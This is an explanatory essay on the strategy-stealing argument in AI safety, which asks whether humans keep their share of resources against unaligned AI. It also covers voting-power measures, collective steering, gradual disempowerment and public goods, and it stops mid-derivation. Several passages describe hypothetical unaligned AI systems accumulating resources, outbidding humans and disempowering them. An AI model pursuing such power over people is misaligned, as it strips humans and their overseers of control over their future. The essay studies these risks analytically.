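# Keeping a share of resources and steering collective outcomes

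## The argument from equal strategies to a proportional future

The strategy-stealing argument in AI safety concerns how humans and AI systems that do not share human aims would divide control of the long-run future. In the standard case, from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the other 99%. If humans can gain resources as effectively as the AI, relative to what each already holds, then both sides keep their shares, and in expectation about 99% of the universe's resources end up serving human purposes. The same reasoning seems to extend to any set of groups. If they all gain resources equally effectively, each group keeps its share, and the future reflects its values in that proportion.

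Most of the debate has been about whether humans could keep pace, rather than what they would have if they did. A group with a secure tenth of the world's money, land and computing power may still face an arms race that it never wanted and cannot end. A related worry, called *gradual disempowerment*, is that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people step by step. The 2025 position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent this.

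### The terms of the argument

A group here is any set of people or agents that has common aims, holds resources and acts as one party, such as a family, a state, or a thousand copies of one AI system. Its flexible resources are assets that serve many aims and whose use it can decide later, such as money, computing power and land. Its relative share is the fraction of all flexible resources that it holds.

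Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the far future, humans with about the same resources have a counterpart that gives them about as much influence, to use as they later see fit. If so, an AI built to make paperclips gains no advantage from already knowing its goal. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* restates the idea with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against a paperclip maximiser. The two behave identically until the last step, when the utilitarian turns its resources into happy minds and the maximiser turns its resources into paperclips.

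Humans could hardly manage this unaided against machines that think faster, so the argument also assumes intent alignment, meaning that the humans' own AI systems try to do what the people they work for want. Christiano has in mind a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep the owner in charge of the proceeds, or simply to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a specific one, such as to start a car company because cars are profitable.

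The word "stealing" comes from the mathematics of two-player games. In a game where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. This does not require spying on the opponent. Similarly, Christiano explained in the comments on his post that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a plan, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the assumption, asked why he did not call this "strategy matching", since "stealing" suggests literal copying. Christiano answered that strategy stealing does not usually involve actual stealing, only the use of a hypothetical strategy that the second player could have used.

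*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog essay, uses money to show why relative growth should matter so much. Someone with $100 mistakenly gives half of it to a rival firm. The rival triples its money every year, while the owner only doubles the remaining $50. After five years the owner has $1,600 and the rival $12,150, so the owner's share of their combined money has fallen from half to about 12%. After ten years it is under 2%, even though the owner's $50 has grown about a thousandfold. The essay then considers a fund that starts with $1 million and loses $100,000 of it to a competitor. Its remedy is to split the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000, each of which invests as the competitor does. Each fund should then expect the competitor's return, and the nine together keep 90% of the combined money.

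### Taylor's symmetry argument

That remedy is an informal version of a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* before Christiano wrote. His 99% case builds on her theorem.

Taylor models the contest for the future as a game with n players. Each player i chooses an action A<sub>i</sub> and ends up with a fraction s<sub>i</sub>(X, A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub>) of everything, where X is an unknown fact about the world that may also affect the result. The game is unit-sum if no fraction is negative and the fractions always add up to 1. It is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap payoffs. A coalition is a set of players with a common policy, which may be random. Christiano's case fits this model if each 1% of the world's resources counts as one player, so that humans are a coalition of 99 and the unaligned AI is a coalition of one.

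Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. According to the theorem, if the coalition knows the policy of the players outside it, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single opposing coalition. It contains at most 1/k of the players.
2. Divide the large coalition into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposition. Any players left over may do as they like.
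3. Let each team draw its actions at random, independently of the other teams, with the same probabilities that the opposition uses.
4. There are now k teams of equal size, all behaving alike in a game where names make no difference. Each must expect the same payoff.
5. Since all payoffs together come to 1, none of these k equal payoffs can exceed 1/k. The opposition therefore gets at most 1/k, and the large coalition gets the rest.

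With k = 100, each of the 99 human teams does as well as the AI, so the AI's expected share is at most 1%.

The humans in this proof need no insight of their own into X. Taylor had made the same point in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, with a hypothetical example. In ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, but nobody knows which, and people are buying solar panels that absorb one colour or the other. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green, an AI that invests for an undecided user can put 60% of the user's budget into green panels and 40% into blue. A user with a tenth of all panels will then produce a tenth of the energy under either sun, though someone who guessed the colour correctly would do better.

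A commenter on Taylor's post noticed that the guarantee is weaker than "proportional" suggests. The guaranteed share changes in steps, so a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can count on only half of the value. For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue, and whoever is in the smaller colour group splits all the value. Two players form a coalition and choose one colour each. If the other three all pick blue, the lone red player wins everything for the pair. If the three split two and one, the smaller group contains one player from each side, and each side gets half. The other three are 60% of the players, but they can never get more than 50% of the value. With only three players, two who choose different colours always leave the third with nothing.

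Small groups have no guarantee. Taylor proves this with another game, in which players choose among k actions and those who chose the most popular one divide the value. A majority that secretly picks an action at random and plays it together always wins, while an outsider has only a 1 in k chance of guessing it. With enough actions, the majority takes nearly all the value. The theorem therefore protects a large majority against the remainder, but it doesn't protect a group with 10% against a coordinated 90%.

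Copying does not work in general for one player among many either. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines when one player can be sure of an equal share, 1/n of the total, in symmetric games with more than two players and a fixed total. The opponents must all use the same strategy, and they must change it slowly enough for the player to learn it. If either condition fails, there are games in which no method works. If both hold, a player can simply repeat what one opponent did in the previous round. The player's average shortfall per round is then at most (V + 1)/T, where T is the number of rounds and V measures how far the opponents' changes of strategy shifted the payoffs over all rounds. If V is 9 over a thousand rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.01, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Real groups use different strategies and react to each other, so for most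 of them keeping pace is an assumption that no theorem supports.

Taylor also points out that the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. A landlocked country, for example, cannot copy a port's strategy. An "action" in the model therefore has to mean something like a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan. She leaves open how to interpret a rival's conduct in those terms so that someone in a different position can copy it.

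### What a fixed total leaves out

The unit-sum condition assumes that players care only about their fraction of the total, since the fractions themselves always add up to 1. If W is the total value to be divided, a group with share s<sub>i</sub> receives s<sub>i</sub> × W, and Taylor's theorem gives a lower bound only for s<sub>i</sub>. Keeping its share therefore protects everything the group has at stake if W is fixed, but if W depends on how the players behave, the group can keep its share and still lose most of what it had.

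Copying can itself cause this. Suppose a hundred players each choose to grow carefully or recklessly. A reckless player claims twice as much as a careful one when the value is divided, but also destroys half a per cent of the original total. With one reckless AI and 99 careful human players, the humans get 99/101 of the value, about 98%, and the total is 0.995, so they hold about 0.975. If they copy the AI to win back the missing percentage point, they get 99% of a total that has fallen to 0.5, so their share rises by about one point but their holdings fall by about half, to 0.495. Likewise, if everyone buys mostly green-absorbing solar panels and the sun turns blue, the undecided user still has a tenth of the energy, but there is much less energy in total.

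Lukas Finnveden made the general objection in a comment on Christiano's post that Taylor's argument works only if the game is zero-sum, and the real world is not. (Subtracting 1/n from each of the n players' payoffs turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, so the two are equivalent.) Finnveden lists three problems that arise when the total payoff can vary. A group can threaten to destroy value, some groups may want others to have less, and small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to things that benefit everybody, such as a lower risk of extinction. Small groups that contribute less might even end up with a larger share than they started with.

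Dai later built a small game to isolate the problem, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Players A and B compete for a single prize, worth 3 to the winner. A values a victory by B at 2, but B gets nothing from a victory by A. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and otherwise leaves both with nothing. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

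On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing and a certain 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders. A has the same button as B and the first chance to use it, but A's best move by its own values is to give up all influence, because the struggle is likely to destroy what both of them want. Dai thinks technological races are plainly of this type. The example depends on A placing some value on B's victory, and two sides with nothing in common would both press. Still, it shows that a side can be able to match a rival without having good reason to do so.

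### Four premises

Christiano also considered the total. In his view, the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are possible. He argues that present decisions hardly affect what is possible in the long run, since that depends mostly on distant stars, and the decades by which people might delay settling space are short by comparison. He also expects groups with different aims to approach an efficient outcome, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Until they reach one, some change exists that nobody has reason to oppose. He allows that groups will not obviously approach efficiency, because bargaining can fail. If both points hold, groups can compete only over the relative weight of their preferences, and much of that weight comes from holding resources.

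In her earlier post, Taylor similarly infers outcomes from power. She expects that, unless a disaster stops everyone from reaching space, humans' share of the resources there will be close to their share of power at departure.

Neither of them sets the argument out as a list of premises. The following reconstruction separates four claims that it combines.

1. Matching: a group can copy its rivals' ways of gaining resources, or find equally good ones, and so keep its relative share.
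2. Conversion: the group can later use those resources to get what it wants.
3. Fixed possibilities: competition between the groups hardly changes what they can achieve in the end.
4. Efficient bargaining: the groups end at an efficient outcome.

Efficiency alone does not guarantee a proportional result. If two groups divide a hundred galaxies and each wants as many as it can get, every complete division is efficient, including one in which a single group takes all hundred. Matching and conversion add that each group can refuse every deal and use its own share for its own aims. Fixed possibilities ensures that the total being shared has not shrunk. Since no group has to accept less than it could get alone, bargaining can only improve on this position. Every group therefore ends up with at least what its share could achieve, and the groups miss no gain that all of them could have agreed on.

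Most objections to the strategy-stealing assumption fall under one of these headings, and the categories of known failures in Finnveden's comment fit them fairly well. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because it is easier to check whether an AI is serving them, which is a problem for matching. The absence of a fixed total bears on fixed possibilities and on bargaining. Finnveden's remaining category is that people want more than flexible influence over the far future. They also want to stay alive in the meantime, and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without losing their minds. This is a problem for conversion, because resources in a thousand years do not compensate someone who died in the first ten.

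Carlsmith argues for a similar separation because the remedies differ. When competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative would, all of them have a reason to coordinate, and the remaining problem, a hard one, is how to do it. Rivals with values like those of locusts, who want to consume resources as fast as possible and for no further purpose, pose a different problem. Such a rival might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would copy that, and the locusts have no reason to agree to stop, because they like things as they are. This is a failure of matching, and it would remain even if every wasteful race between ordinary rivals had ended.

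### Flexible influence and an acceptable outcome

Dai's main complaint about Christiano's post was that people use one name for two claims. The narrow claim, which Christiano defined, is that humans can capture as much flexible influence as a similarly sized unaligned AI. The broad claim adds that the universe and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that participants in the debate, himself included, had been shifting between the two, and asked whether there should be separate terms. Christiano had just explained that he meant the assumption to be used within a larger argument of the form "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome". An argument of that form requires the broad claim. The narrow claim is the matching premise, and the broad claim is all four premises together.

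Dai also considered a case in which converting resources lets one of the two claims hold while the other fails. Suppose the unaligned AI uses up things humans would have valued to get things it values, and the aligned AI copies it, keeping pace by every measure of resources. Humans later work out what they really want and find that the materials for it are gone. Dai withdrew the example almost at once, because Christiano had proposed copying only as an interim policy, for perhaps the first thousand years, before anyone draws on most of the universe's resources. That reply works well for galaxies, but less well for things that exist only on Earth and that a thousand years of competition could use up, such as a species or a language.

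Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default that lacks a clean proof. He finds it useful mainly as a starting point for looking for ways it fails, and he lists eleven. The most important is that alignment may be hard, in which case an unaligned AI has better thinking available and humans have nothing equivalent with which to copy its strategy. Humans are also physically vulnerable, so an AI that can survive a war or a pandemic can pursue plans that people cannot copy. Some manoeuvres, such as clever use of a parliament's rules, favour particular values and yield nothing that others could take over. A minority may also profit from threats. In the comments, he added a failure that he thought belonged in the post, which is that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

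One of his caveats is that a majority with 99% of the resources can do better than its proportional share if it coordinates to shut the unaligned systems down. Copying the remaining 1% is the fallback for a majority that cannot do this. Taylor's proof requires coordination within each of the 99 human teams but not between them, so it would apply just as well if the teams could not agree on anything. Stopping the minority requires the teams to act together, and the proof does not imply that they can.

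The rest of the argument assumes that matching holds for every group, including small ones, which is more than Taylor proved. Under this assumption, every group has AI systems that try to do what it wants and no rival outgrows it, so a group that holds 10% of the world's flexible resources today will still hold 10% in a century. Whether that century goes well for the group depends on conversion, fixed possibilities and efficient bargaining.

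## What a share, influence and steering are, and how to measure them

A group's share is what it owns, such as a secure 10% of the world's flexible resources. Its influence is a separate matter, namely how much difference it can make to events. A third question is whether anyone, alone or with others, can steer society, meaning change the direction of society as a whole.

### Three quantities that can move separately

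Besides its relative share, a group has influence, which is how much its choices or preferences change what happens. Influence depends on what other groups do and on the rules that turn choices into outcomes. Steering is the ability to choose among paths for society as a whole and to change course later. A single group can have this ability, or all groups can have it together, even when none of them has much influence alone.

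Suppose that groups A, B and C hold 48%, 37% and 15% of all resources, have votes in the same proportions, and decide common questions by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, and none can pass one alone. If trade later changes their holdings to 49%, 49% and 2%, C has lost most of its share, but influence and steering are unchanged because any two groups can still pass a proposal.

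If the holdings stay at 48%, 37% and 15% but a new charter gives A the sole right to decide, B and C lose all their influence over common questions without losing any property. The council can still act as readily as before. If each group is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, half of all proposals pass under either charter.

If the charter instead requires all three groups to agree, their holdings stay the same and they are still one another's equals, but only one proposal in eight passes, so the council loses most of its ability to change anything.

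### From shares to influence

Scholars have tried to measure influence under voting rules since the 1940s. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) reviews the two best-known measures. Both are based on the idea of a decisive voter, whose support turns a losing side into a winning one.

Lionel Penrose proposed the Banzhaf index in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. For each of n voters, the other n − 1 can form 2<sup>n−1</sup> sets of supporters. A voter's index is the fraction of these sets that would lose the vote without that voter and win it with them. If three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes and need a majority, each faces four possible sets of supporters: neither of the others, only the first, only the second, or both. The voter is decisive in the two cases where exactly one of the others is in favour. All three therefore have an index of 1/2, including the one with 2% of the votes.

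The Shapley-Shubik index, from 1954, uses orders of voters instead of sets. Voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the decisive voter is the one who completes the majority. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is decisive. If three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes, whoever comes second completes the majority. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

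If there are only two voters, with 51 and 49 votes, the larger one decides everything, so both indices give it 1 and the smaller voter 0. A lead of two percentage points in share can therefore give a voter all the influence, although a lead of 47 points can give no advantage.

Napel's example with five voters is less extreme. The voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The voter with 35 votes has 45% of the total power by the Shapley-Shubik index and 44% by the Banzhaf index, when the Banzhaf values are rescaled to add up to 100%. The voter with 20 votes has 20% by either index, and each of the smallest has about 12%. The Banzhaf index suits a vote on a proposal that nobody can amend, while the Shapley-Shubik index suits a negotiation in which the last supporter needed can ask for concessions.

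Banzhaf developed his index to attack the voting system of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York. The textbook section *Calculating Power* recounts that the county gave its six districts 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, in proportion to population, and required 58 to pass a proposal. Any two of the three largest districts could reach 58, but one of them together with all three smaller districts had at most 56. North Hempstead, with 21 votes, could therefore never change a result, even though it had 18% of the votes, roughly its share of the population.

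These cases all concern decisions with a single answer for everybody. If the groups are dividing something, such as galaxies or tonnes of steel, a group with 2% can use its 2% without needing a majority. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, reports that Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish power as a prize, which members divide, from power as influence over what a body does. Taylor's unit-sum game, with its fixed total, treats power as a prize. The sociologist James Coleman objected to applying that model to collective bodies in general. When a legislature passes a law or provides a public good, the consequences for each member are usually fixed, and there are no spoils to bargain over.

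Influence may also come from knowledge that is useful only once, as in Christiano's example of parliamentary rules. Suppose a party discovers a forgotten procedure that lets it protect one forest from logging. It has changed the outcome without gaining seats or money. A rival with the same number of seats cannot match this by growing at the same rate, and copying the manoeuvre would only protect the same forest again. Because the influence is tied to one result, the party cannot store or redirect it as it could a resource.

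### The power of a collectivity to act

Neither index measures how much the members can do together. Coleman's 1971 paper adds a measure of this, the body's power to act. If each of n members votes for or against, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible voting patterns, and the body's power to act is the fraction of these patterns that lead to action. An early version of the paper is Coleman (1968), *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*.

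Eleven equal members can vote yes or no in 2,048 different patterns. Under simple majority, passing a proposal takes six yes votes. Exactly half of the patterns have at least six, which makes the group's power to act 1/2. Under unanimity, only one pattern passes the proposal, so the power to act is 1/2,048. Each member has 1/11 of the total power under both rules, so relative power alone doesn't show how much less able the group is to act under unanimity.

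Coleman also split each member's power into two kinds. The power to prevent action is the chance that a member could have stopped a proposal that passed. The power to initiate action is the chance that a member could have made a failed proposal pass. The values for eleven equal members are as follows.

| Votes needed | Patterns that lead to action | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate | Each member's Banzhaf index |
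|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 8 | 232 | 0.113 | 0.517 | 0.066 | 0.117 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Moving from simple majority to unanimity also reduces each member's influence in absolute terms, since the Banzhaf index falls from 0.246 to 0.001. The top and bottom rows show that the body's ability to act can also change while each member's influence stays the same. A member is decisive only when none of the other ten is in favour if one vote is enough, and only when all ten are if all eleven votes are needed. Each of these happens in one case out of 1,024, so members have the same influence under both rules. But the body acts on 2,047 voting patterns when one vote is enough, and on only one when all eleven are needed.

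A high power to act is not always good. Leech repeats Coleman's example of farmers beside a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, so as a body they have an almost unlimited power to pollute, as in the top row of the table. Stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote, and if every farmer had to agree, that decision would be in the bottom row. A group that can always pollute but can almost never stop is not steering, so a measure of steering has to count the patterns that would take society off its present course.

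The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how a powerful member can mistake a veto for control. When the Fund was being planned in the 1940s, the United States expected to hold 33% of the votes and proposed that major decisions should need four fifths, which would let it block any of them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He wrote in 1943 that the American rule would limit the country's power to obtain changes "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes". The Americans did not trust the new institutions and insisted on their veto. Leech calculates that, for decisions that now need 85% of the votes, the United States has total power to prevent action, but its power to initiate action is close to zero, as is every other member's.

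Coleman applied his measure to the United Nations Security Council and concluded that its rules had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlargement had made matters worse. The figures can be reproduced by ignoring abstentions and counting the voting patterns that pass a motion. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 patterns succeeded, or 2.8%. Since 1965 it has had fifteen members and has needed nine votes, still including all five permanent members, so 848 of 32,768 patterns succeed, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the five vetoes and very little from the enlargement.

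*The Coleman-Shapley-Index* combines the two kinds of measurement. It divides the body's power to act among the members according to what each contributes to it, so their values add up to that power instead of to 1. Each of eleven equal members scores 1/22 under simple majority but 1/22,528 under unanimity, because the body's power to act is much lower under unanimity.

### The Council of the European Union

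The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, is the best-studied case of a body that grew while its voting rules stayed demanding. In *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma* (2003), the economists Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén estimated the chance that a randomly selected issue would pass the Council. They call this the "passage probability", and it is the same measure as Coleman's power to act. Their figures are below.

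| Membership and rules | Passage probability |
|---|---|
| 6 members | 21.9% |
| 9 members | 14.7% |
| 10 members | 13.7% |
| 12 members | 9.8% |
| 15 members | 7.8% |
| 27 members, old rules extended | 2.5% |
| 27 members, Nice Treaty rules | 2.1% |

The Treaty of Nice, agreed in 2000, was meant to prepare the Council for enlargement, but by this measure it made action slightly harder than keeping the old system would have. Its rules required about 74% of the weighted votes and a majority of the states, and a government could also ask for a check that the supporters represented 62% of the population. *Pandora's (Ballot) Box* (Baldwin and Widgrén, 2007) gives the count behind the estimate. The 27 states can form 134,217,728 coalitions, and about 2.7 million of them, or 2.0%, reach the threshold of weighted votes. Leech's calculation also gives about 2%. This agreement confirms the arithmetic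 but doesn't support the model, because all three estimates treat the states' votes as independent coin tosses.

The proposed replacement was a double majority of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. Baldwin and Widgrén (2004), in *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty*, judged that it would preserve the enlarged Union's ability to act. At least 15 of 27 states must vote yes to reach 55%, and about 35% of all voting patterns meet this requirement. The population requirement lowers the passage probability below that. French and Dutch voters rejected the Constitutional Treaty in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty kept the double majority, and the Council began to use it in November 2014.

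Governments had paid more attention to their power relative to one another than to the Council's ability to act. Leech observes that in the negotiations at Nice they were largely concerned with how easily they could block decisions. Relative power and the ability to act can partly be separated. *Pandora's (Ballot) Box*, by Baldwin and Widgrén, proposes a repair of the Nice rules that could restore much of the Council's ability to act without greatly changing the distribution of power among the members.

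A passage probability of 2% does not mean that 98% of proposals failed. Baldwin and Widgrén's *Does the EU need a new Treaty?* (2007) reports that after ten states joined in 2004, fewer laws passed, but they passed faster. They think this happened because the European Commission, which drafts most proposals, expected trouble and introduced only the less controversial ones. If so, the share of proposals that passed would be a poor guide to the Council's ability to act, because the more controversial ones never reached a vote.

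Real Instituto Elcano's *Is the double majority really double* considers the criticism that the Nice rules are ineffective largely exaggerated. It prefers cruder but more realistic methods to calculations of voting power. Governments negotiate, trade favours and amend proposals until enough of them can agree, so their votes are nothing like coin tosses. Coleman himself said that his analysis of rules gives no basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input to such predictions. The estimates are most informative as comparisons. They show how much more agreement the members had to reach by other means after each enlargement, but give little indication of whether they would reach it.

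### Equal influence when nobody has any

Ronald Dworkin's 1987 essay on political equality draws the same distinction, between a person's *impact* and their *influence*. Impact is the difference a person makes alone, by voting or choosing one way instead of another. Influence also includes the difference they make by persuading or leading others to do the same. The Banzhaf index measures impact. A newspaper owner and a reader with one vote each have equal impact, although the owner may persuade thousands of others how to vote. The argument about shares depends on influence in this wider sense, since a group can spend flexible resources on persuasion.

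Dworkin also distinguished comparing political power among citizens from comparing it between citizens and officials. The first comparison alone can't identify a democracy, because private citizens also have equal power under a totalitarian dictatorship, where none of them has any. Niko Kolodny, who defends democracy as a way for people to live together as social equals, makes the related point in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that people have equal influence when nobody has any. For example, citizens would have perfectly equal influence in a country that settled every law by tossing a coin.

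Equal influence may still be a worthwhile ideal. Kolodny's concern is that no one should be subordinate to anyone else, and deciding laws by coin toss does not make one citizen another's superior. But someone who also cares about the country's direction needs to require that citizens' judgements have some effect on the laws. Proportional influence does not guarantee this either, because ten groups can each have a tenth of all the influence whether the total is large or almost nothing.

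### Steering without a single decision-maker

Coleman's measure assumes a body with members and a voting rule, and humanity as a whole has no such body. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, humanity could steer without a world government, because control does not require command over every part. For example, a shepherd with a sheepdog controls where the flock goes without directing any individual sheep.

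They list four requirements for steering. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them later. The system must have a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The means of action must be sufficient for the disturbances that may arise. The goals of the system's parts must be compatible enough with the goals of the whole. A voting rule covers only the decision step, so Coleman's measure describes one component of steering. A council that can pass any resolution by simple majority may still be unable to steer, because nobody has told it what is happening or nobody carries out its resolutions.

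According to Chin and colleagues, humanity's goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions, and control at this scale is the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop, but Chin and colleagues give the protection of the ozone layer as an example of such control. Scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the layer. States agreed to ban CFCs and enforced the bans, and the layer has gradually been recovering. All three steps of the loop took place, although no single person or office made the decision for humanity.

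One difficulty is that almost anything emerges from the interaction of billions of people, including an arms race, which it would be strange to count as a goal that humanity has set. The ozone case differs because a widely shared wish for a different course produced one. That suggests a test for collective control: if enough groups came to prefer another available path, would some formal or informal process move society to it? A treaty, a vote or a change in social norms can pass this test, but an arms race fails it if every participant would like to leave and none can.

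A group can pass the test even if no participant has much individual influence. In a large electorate voting by simple majority, Napel gives the chance that one voter is decisive as roughly √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of voters. This is about 0.24 for eleven voters and about 0.0008 for a million, but the electorate's power to act is close to 1/2 in both cases. A million voters can change their government although almost none of them will ever cast a decisive vote. A group can also lose its ability to steer while its members' relative influence stays the same.

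Control can mean the capacity to notice a problem and change course. This capacity comes in degrees, and humanity showed some of it in protecting the ozone layer. Some critics object that humanity has never had control and so cannot lose it. They are right if control means planning the whole course of history. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A government can gain control by taking it from its citizens, but the total is not fixed, and several parties can lose control at once without anyone gaining it.

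### Disempowerment with and without a loss of share

Worries about gradual disempowerment usually begin with falling shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment in the economy.

In *relative disempowerment*, humans keep considerable wealth in absolute terms but gradually lose relative economic influence. Suppose humans receive all the income in an economy that produces 100 units. After AI has taken over most work, the economy produces 2,000 units, of which humans receive 200 through investments, welfare payments or a basic income. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 100% to 10%. AI systems receive the other 90%, and markets increasingly respond to their demands. Kulveit and colleagues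 consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chooses.

*Absolute disempowerment* means that humans struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, driving up the price of necessities. If those prices rose tenfold, an income of 200 would buy only what 20 used to buy. It could also happen if an economy organised around the needs of AI stopped maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains on which human life depends.

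In both cases humans lose resources relative to AI. The strategy-stealing assumption, if it holds, rules this out. In the reverse case, shares stay stable but steering disappears. Suppose that ten groups each hold a tenth of the world's resources, with AI systems that faithfully serve them, and that any change of course needs the consent of all ten. By Coleman's measure, the ten together have a power to act of 1/1,024. A century later, each group still has its tenth, and society is still on whatever path it was on when the arrangement began.

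Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the definition. The groups can still command resources, so they meet only half of Kulveit and colleagues' description. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and of any realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. This definition doesn't mention shares, so the ten groups would meet it if they could never repair their arrangement.

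They are better placed than humans who have lost their share, because together they own everything that a repair would need. A larger share for any one of them would not help, because the obstacle is the unanimity rule rather than how shares are distributed. Replacing unanimity with a majority of six would raise their power to act from 1/1,024 to 386/1,024, or about 38%. But if changing the rule also requires unanimity, any one group that prefers things as they are can block the change.

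## Shared goods that proportional shares do not secure

The conversion premise is that a group can turn its resources into what it wants whenever it is ready. This is plausible for things a group can own. A group with a tenth of the world's steel can build its bridges whatever the other groups do with theirs. But no group can buy a tenth of a clean atmosphere for itself, because everyone breathes the same air, and how clean it is depends on what all the groups emit.

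### Public goods and free-riding

Clean air is a public good. The economist Paul Samuelson usually gets credit for bringing the theory of public goods into modern economics in 1954, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the idea further back. A pure public good is *non-rival*, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and *non-excludable*, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Protection from pandemics comes close. If a network of laboratories stops an outbreak early, people on every continent escape the disease, including those who paid nothing, and one person's protection does not reduce anyone else's.

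Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) uses a looser definition, under which a good is public if keeping people out would be infeasible or uneconomic. The same good can be public for some people and private for others. A parade is public for people whose windows overlook the route, but private for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when what each party gets depends mainly on the others' contributions, each would lose more by contributing than it would gain from its own contribution, and its choice has little effect on what the others do. Each can then reason that if the others contribute, it will get the good anyway, and if they do not, its own contribution will not produce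 the good. The same reasoning applies whether groups contribute by paying, as for the laboratories, or by restraining themselves, as with pollution.

Whether a case fits this pattern can depend on who the parties are. The encyclopedia's example is climate change. Nations that persist through the century will all end up worse off than if they had all cut their emissions, so they face a free-rider problem. People who are old and rich today will leave most of the harm to others, so they may not share an interest in the cuts. The groups in the strategy-stealing argument are more like nations, since they are assumed to hold their shares for a very long time.

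Olson tested the idea on the state. Patriotism, ideology and a common culture bind citizens, and they all need law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. He concluded that the members of a large group will not contribute to their common interest, even if they agree unanimously on the aim and the method, unless someone compels them or separately rewards those who contribute. A critic suggested that an organisation could collect pledges and go ahead only if nearly everyone signed. Olson replied that if the project can proceed without one member's signature, that member may as well withhold it, and if it needs every signature, each member can hold out for a bribe.

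### Ten groups, one public good

A small model shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose n groups split a total wealth of 100 equally. Each group i divides its 100/n between private spending, x<sub>i</sub>, and a gift to a single public good. The amount of the public good, G, is the sum of the gifts. Group i's utility is ln(x<sub>i</sub>) + ln(G), so raising either x<sub>i</sub> or G from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising it from 10 to 20.

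1. Each group takes the others' gifts as given. Moving a small amount from private spending to the public good costs it utility at the rate 1/x<sub>i</sub> and gains it utility at the rate 1/G.
2. The group stops giving when these rates are equal, which happens when x<sub>i</sub> = G.
3. All n groups do the same, so their private spending adds up to nG.
4. Private spending and the public good together use up the wealth, so nG + G = 100, and G = 100/(n + 1).

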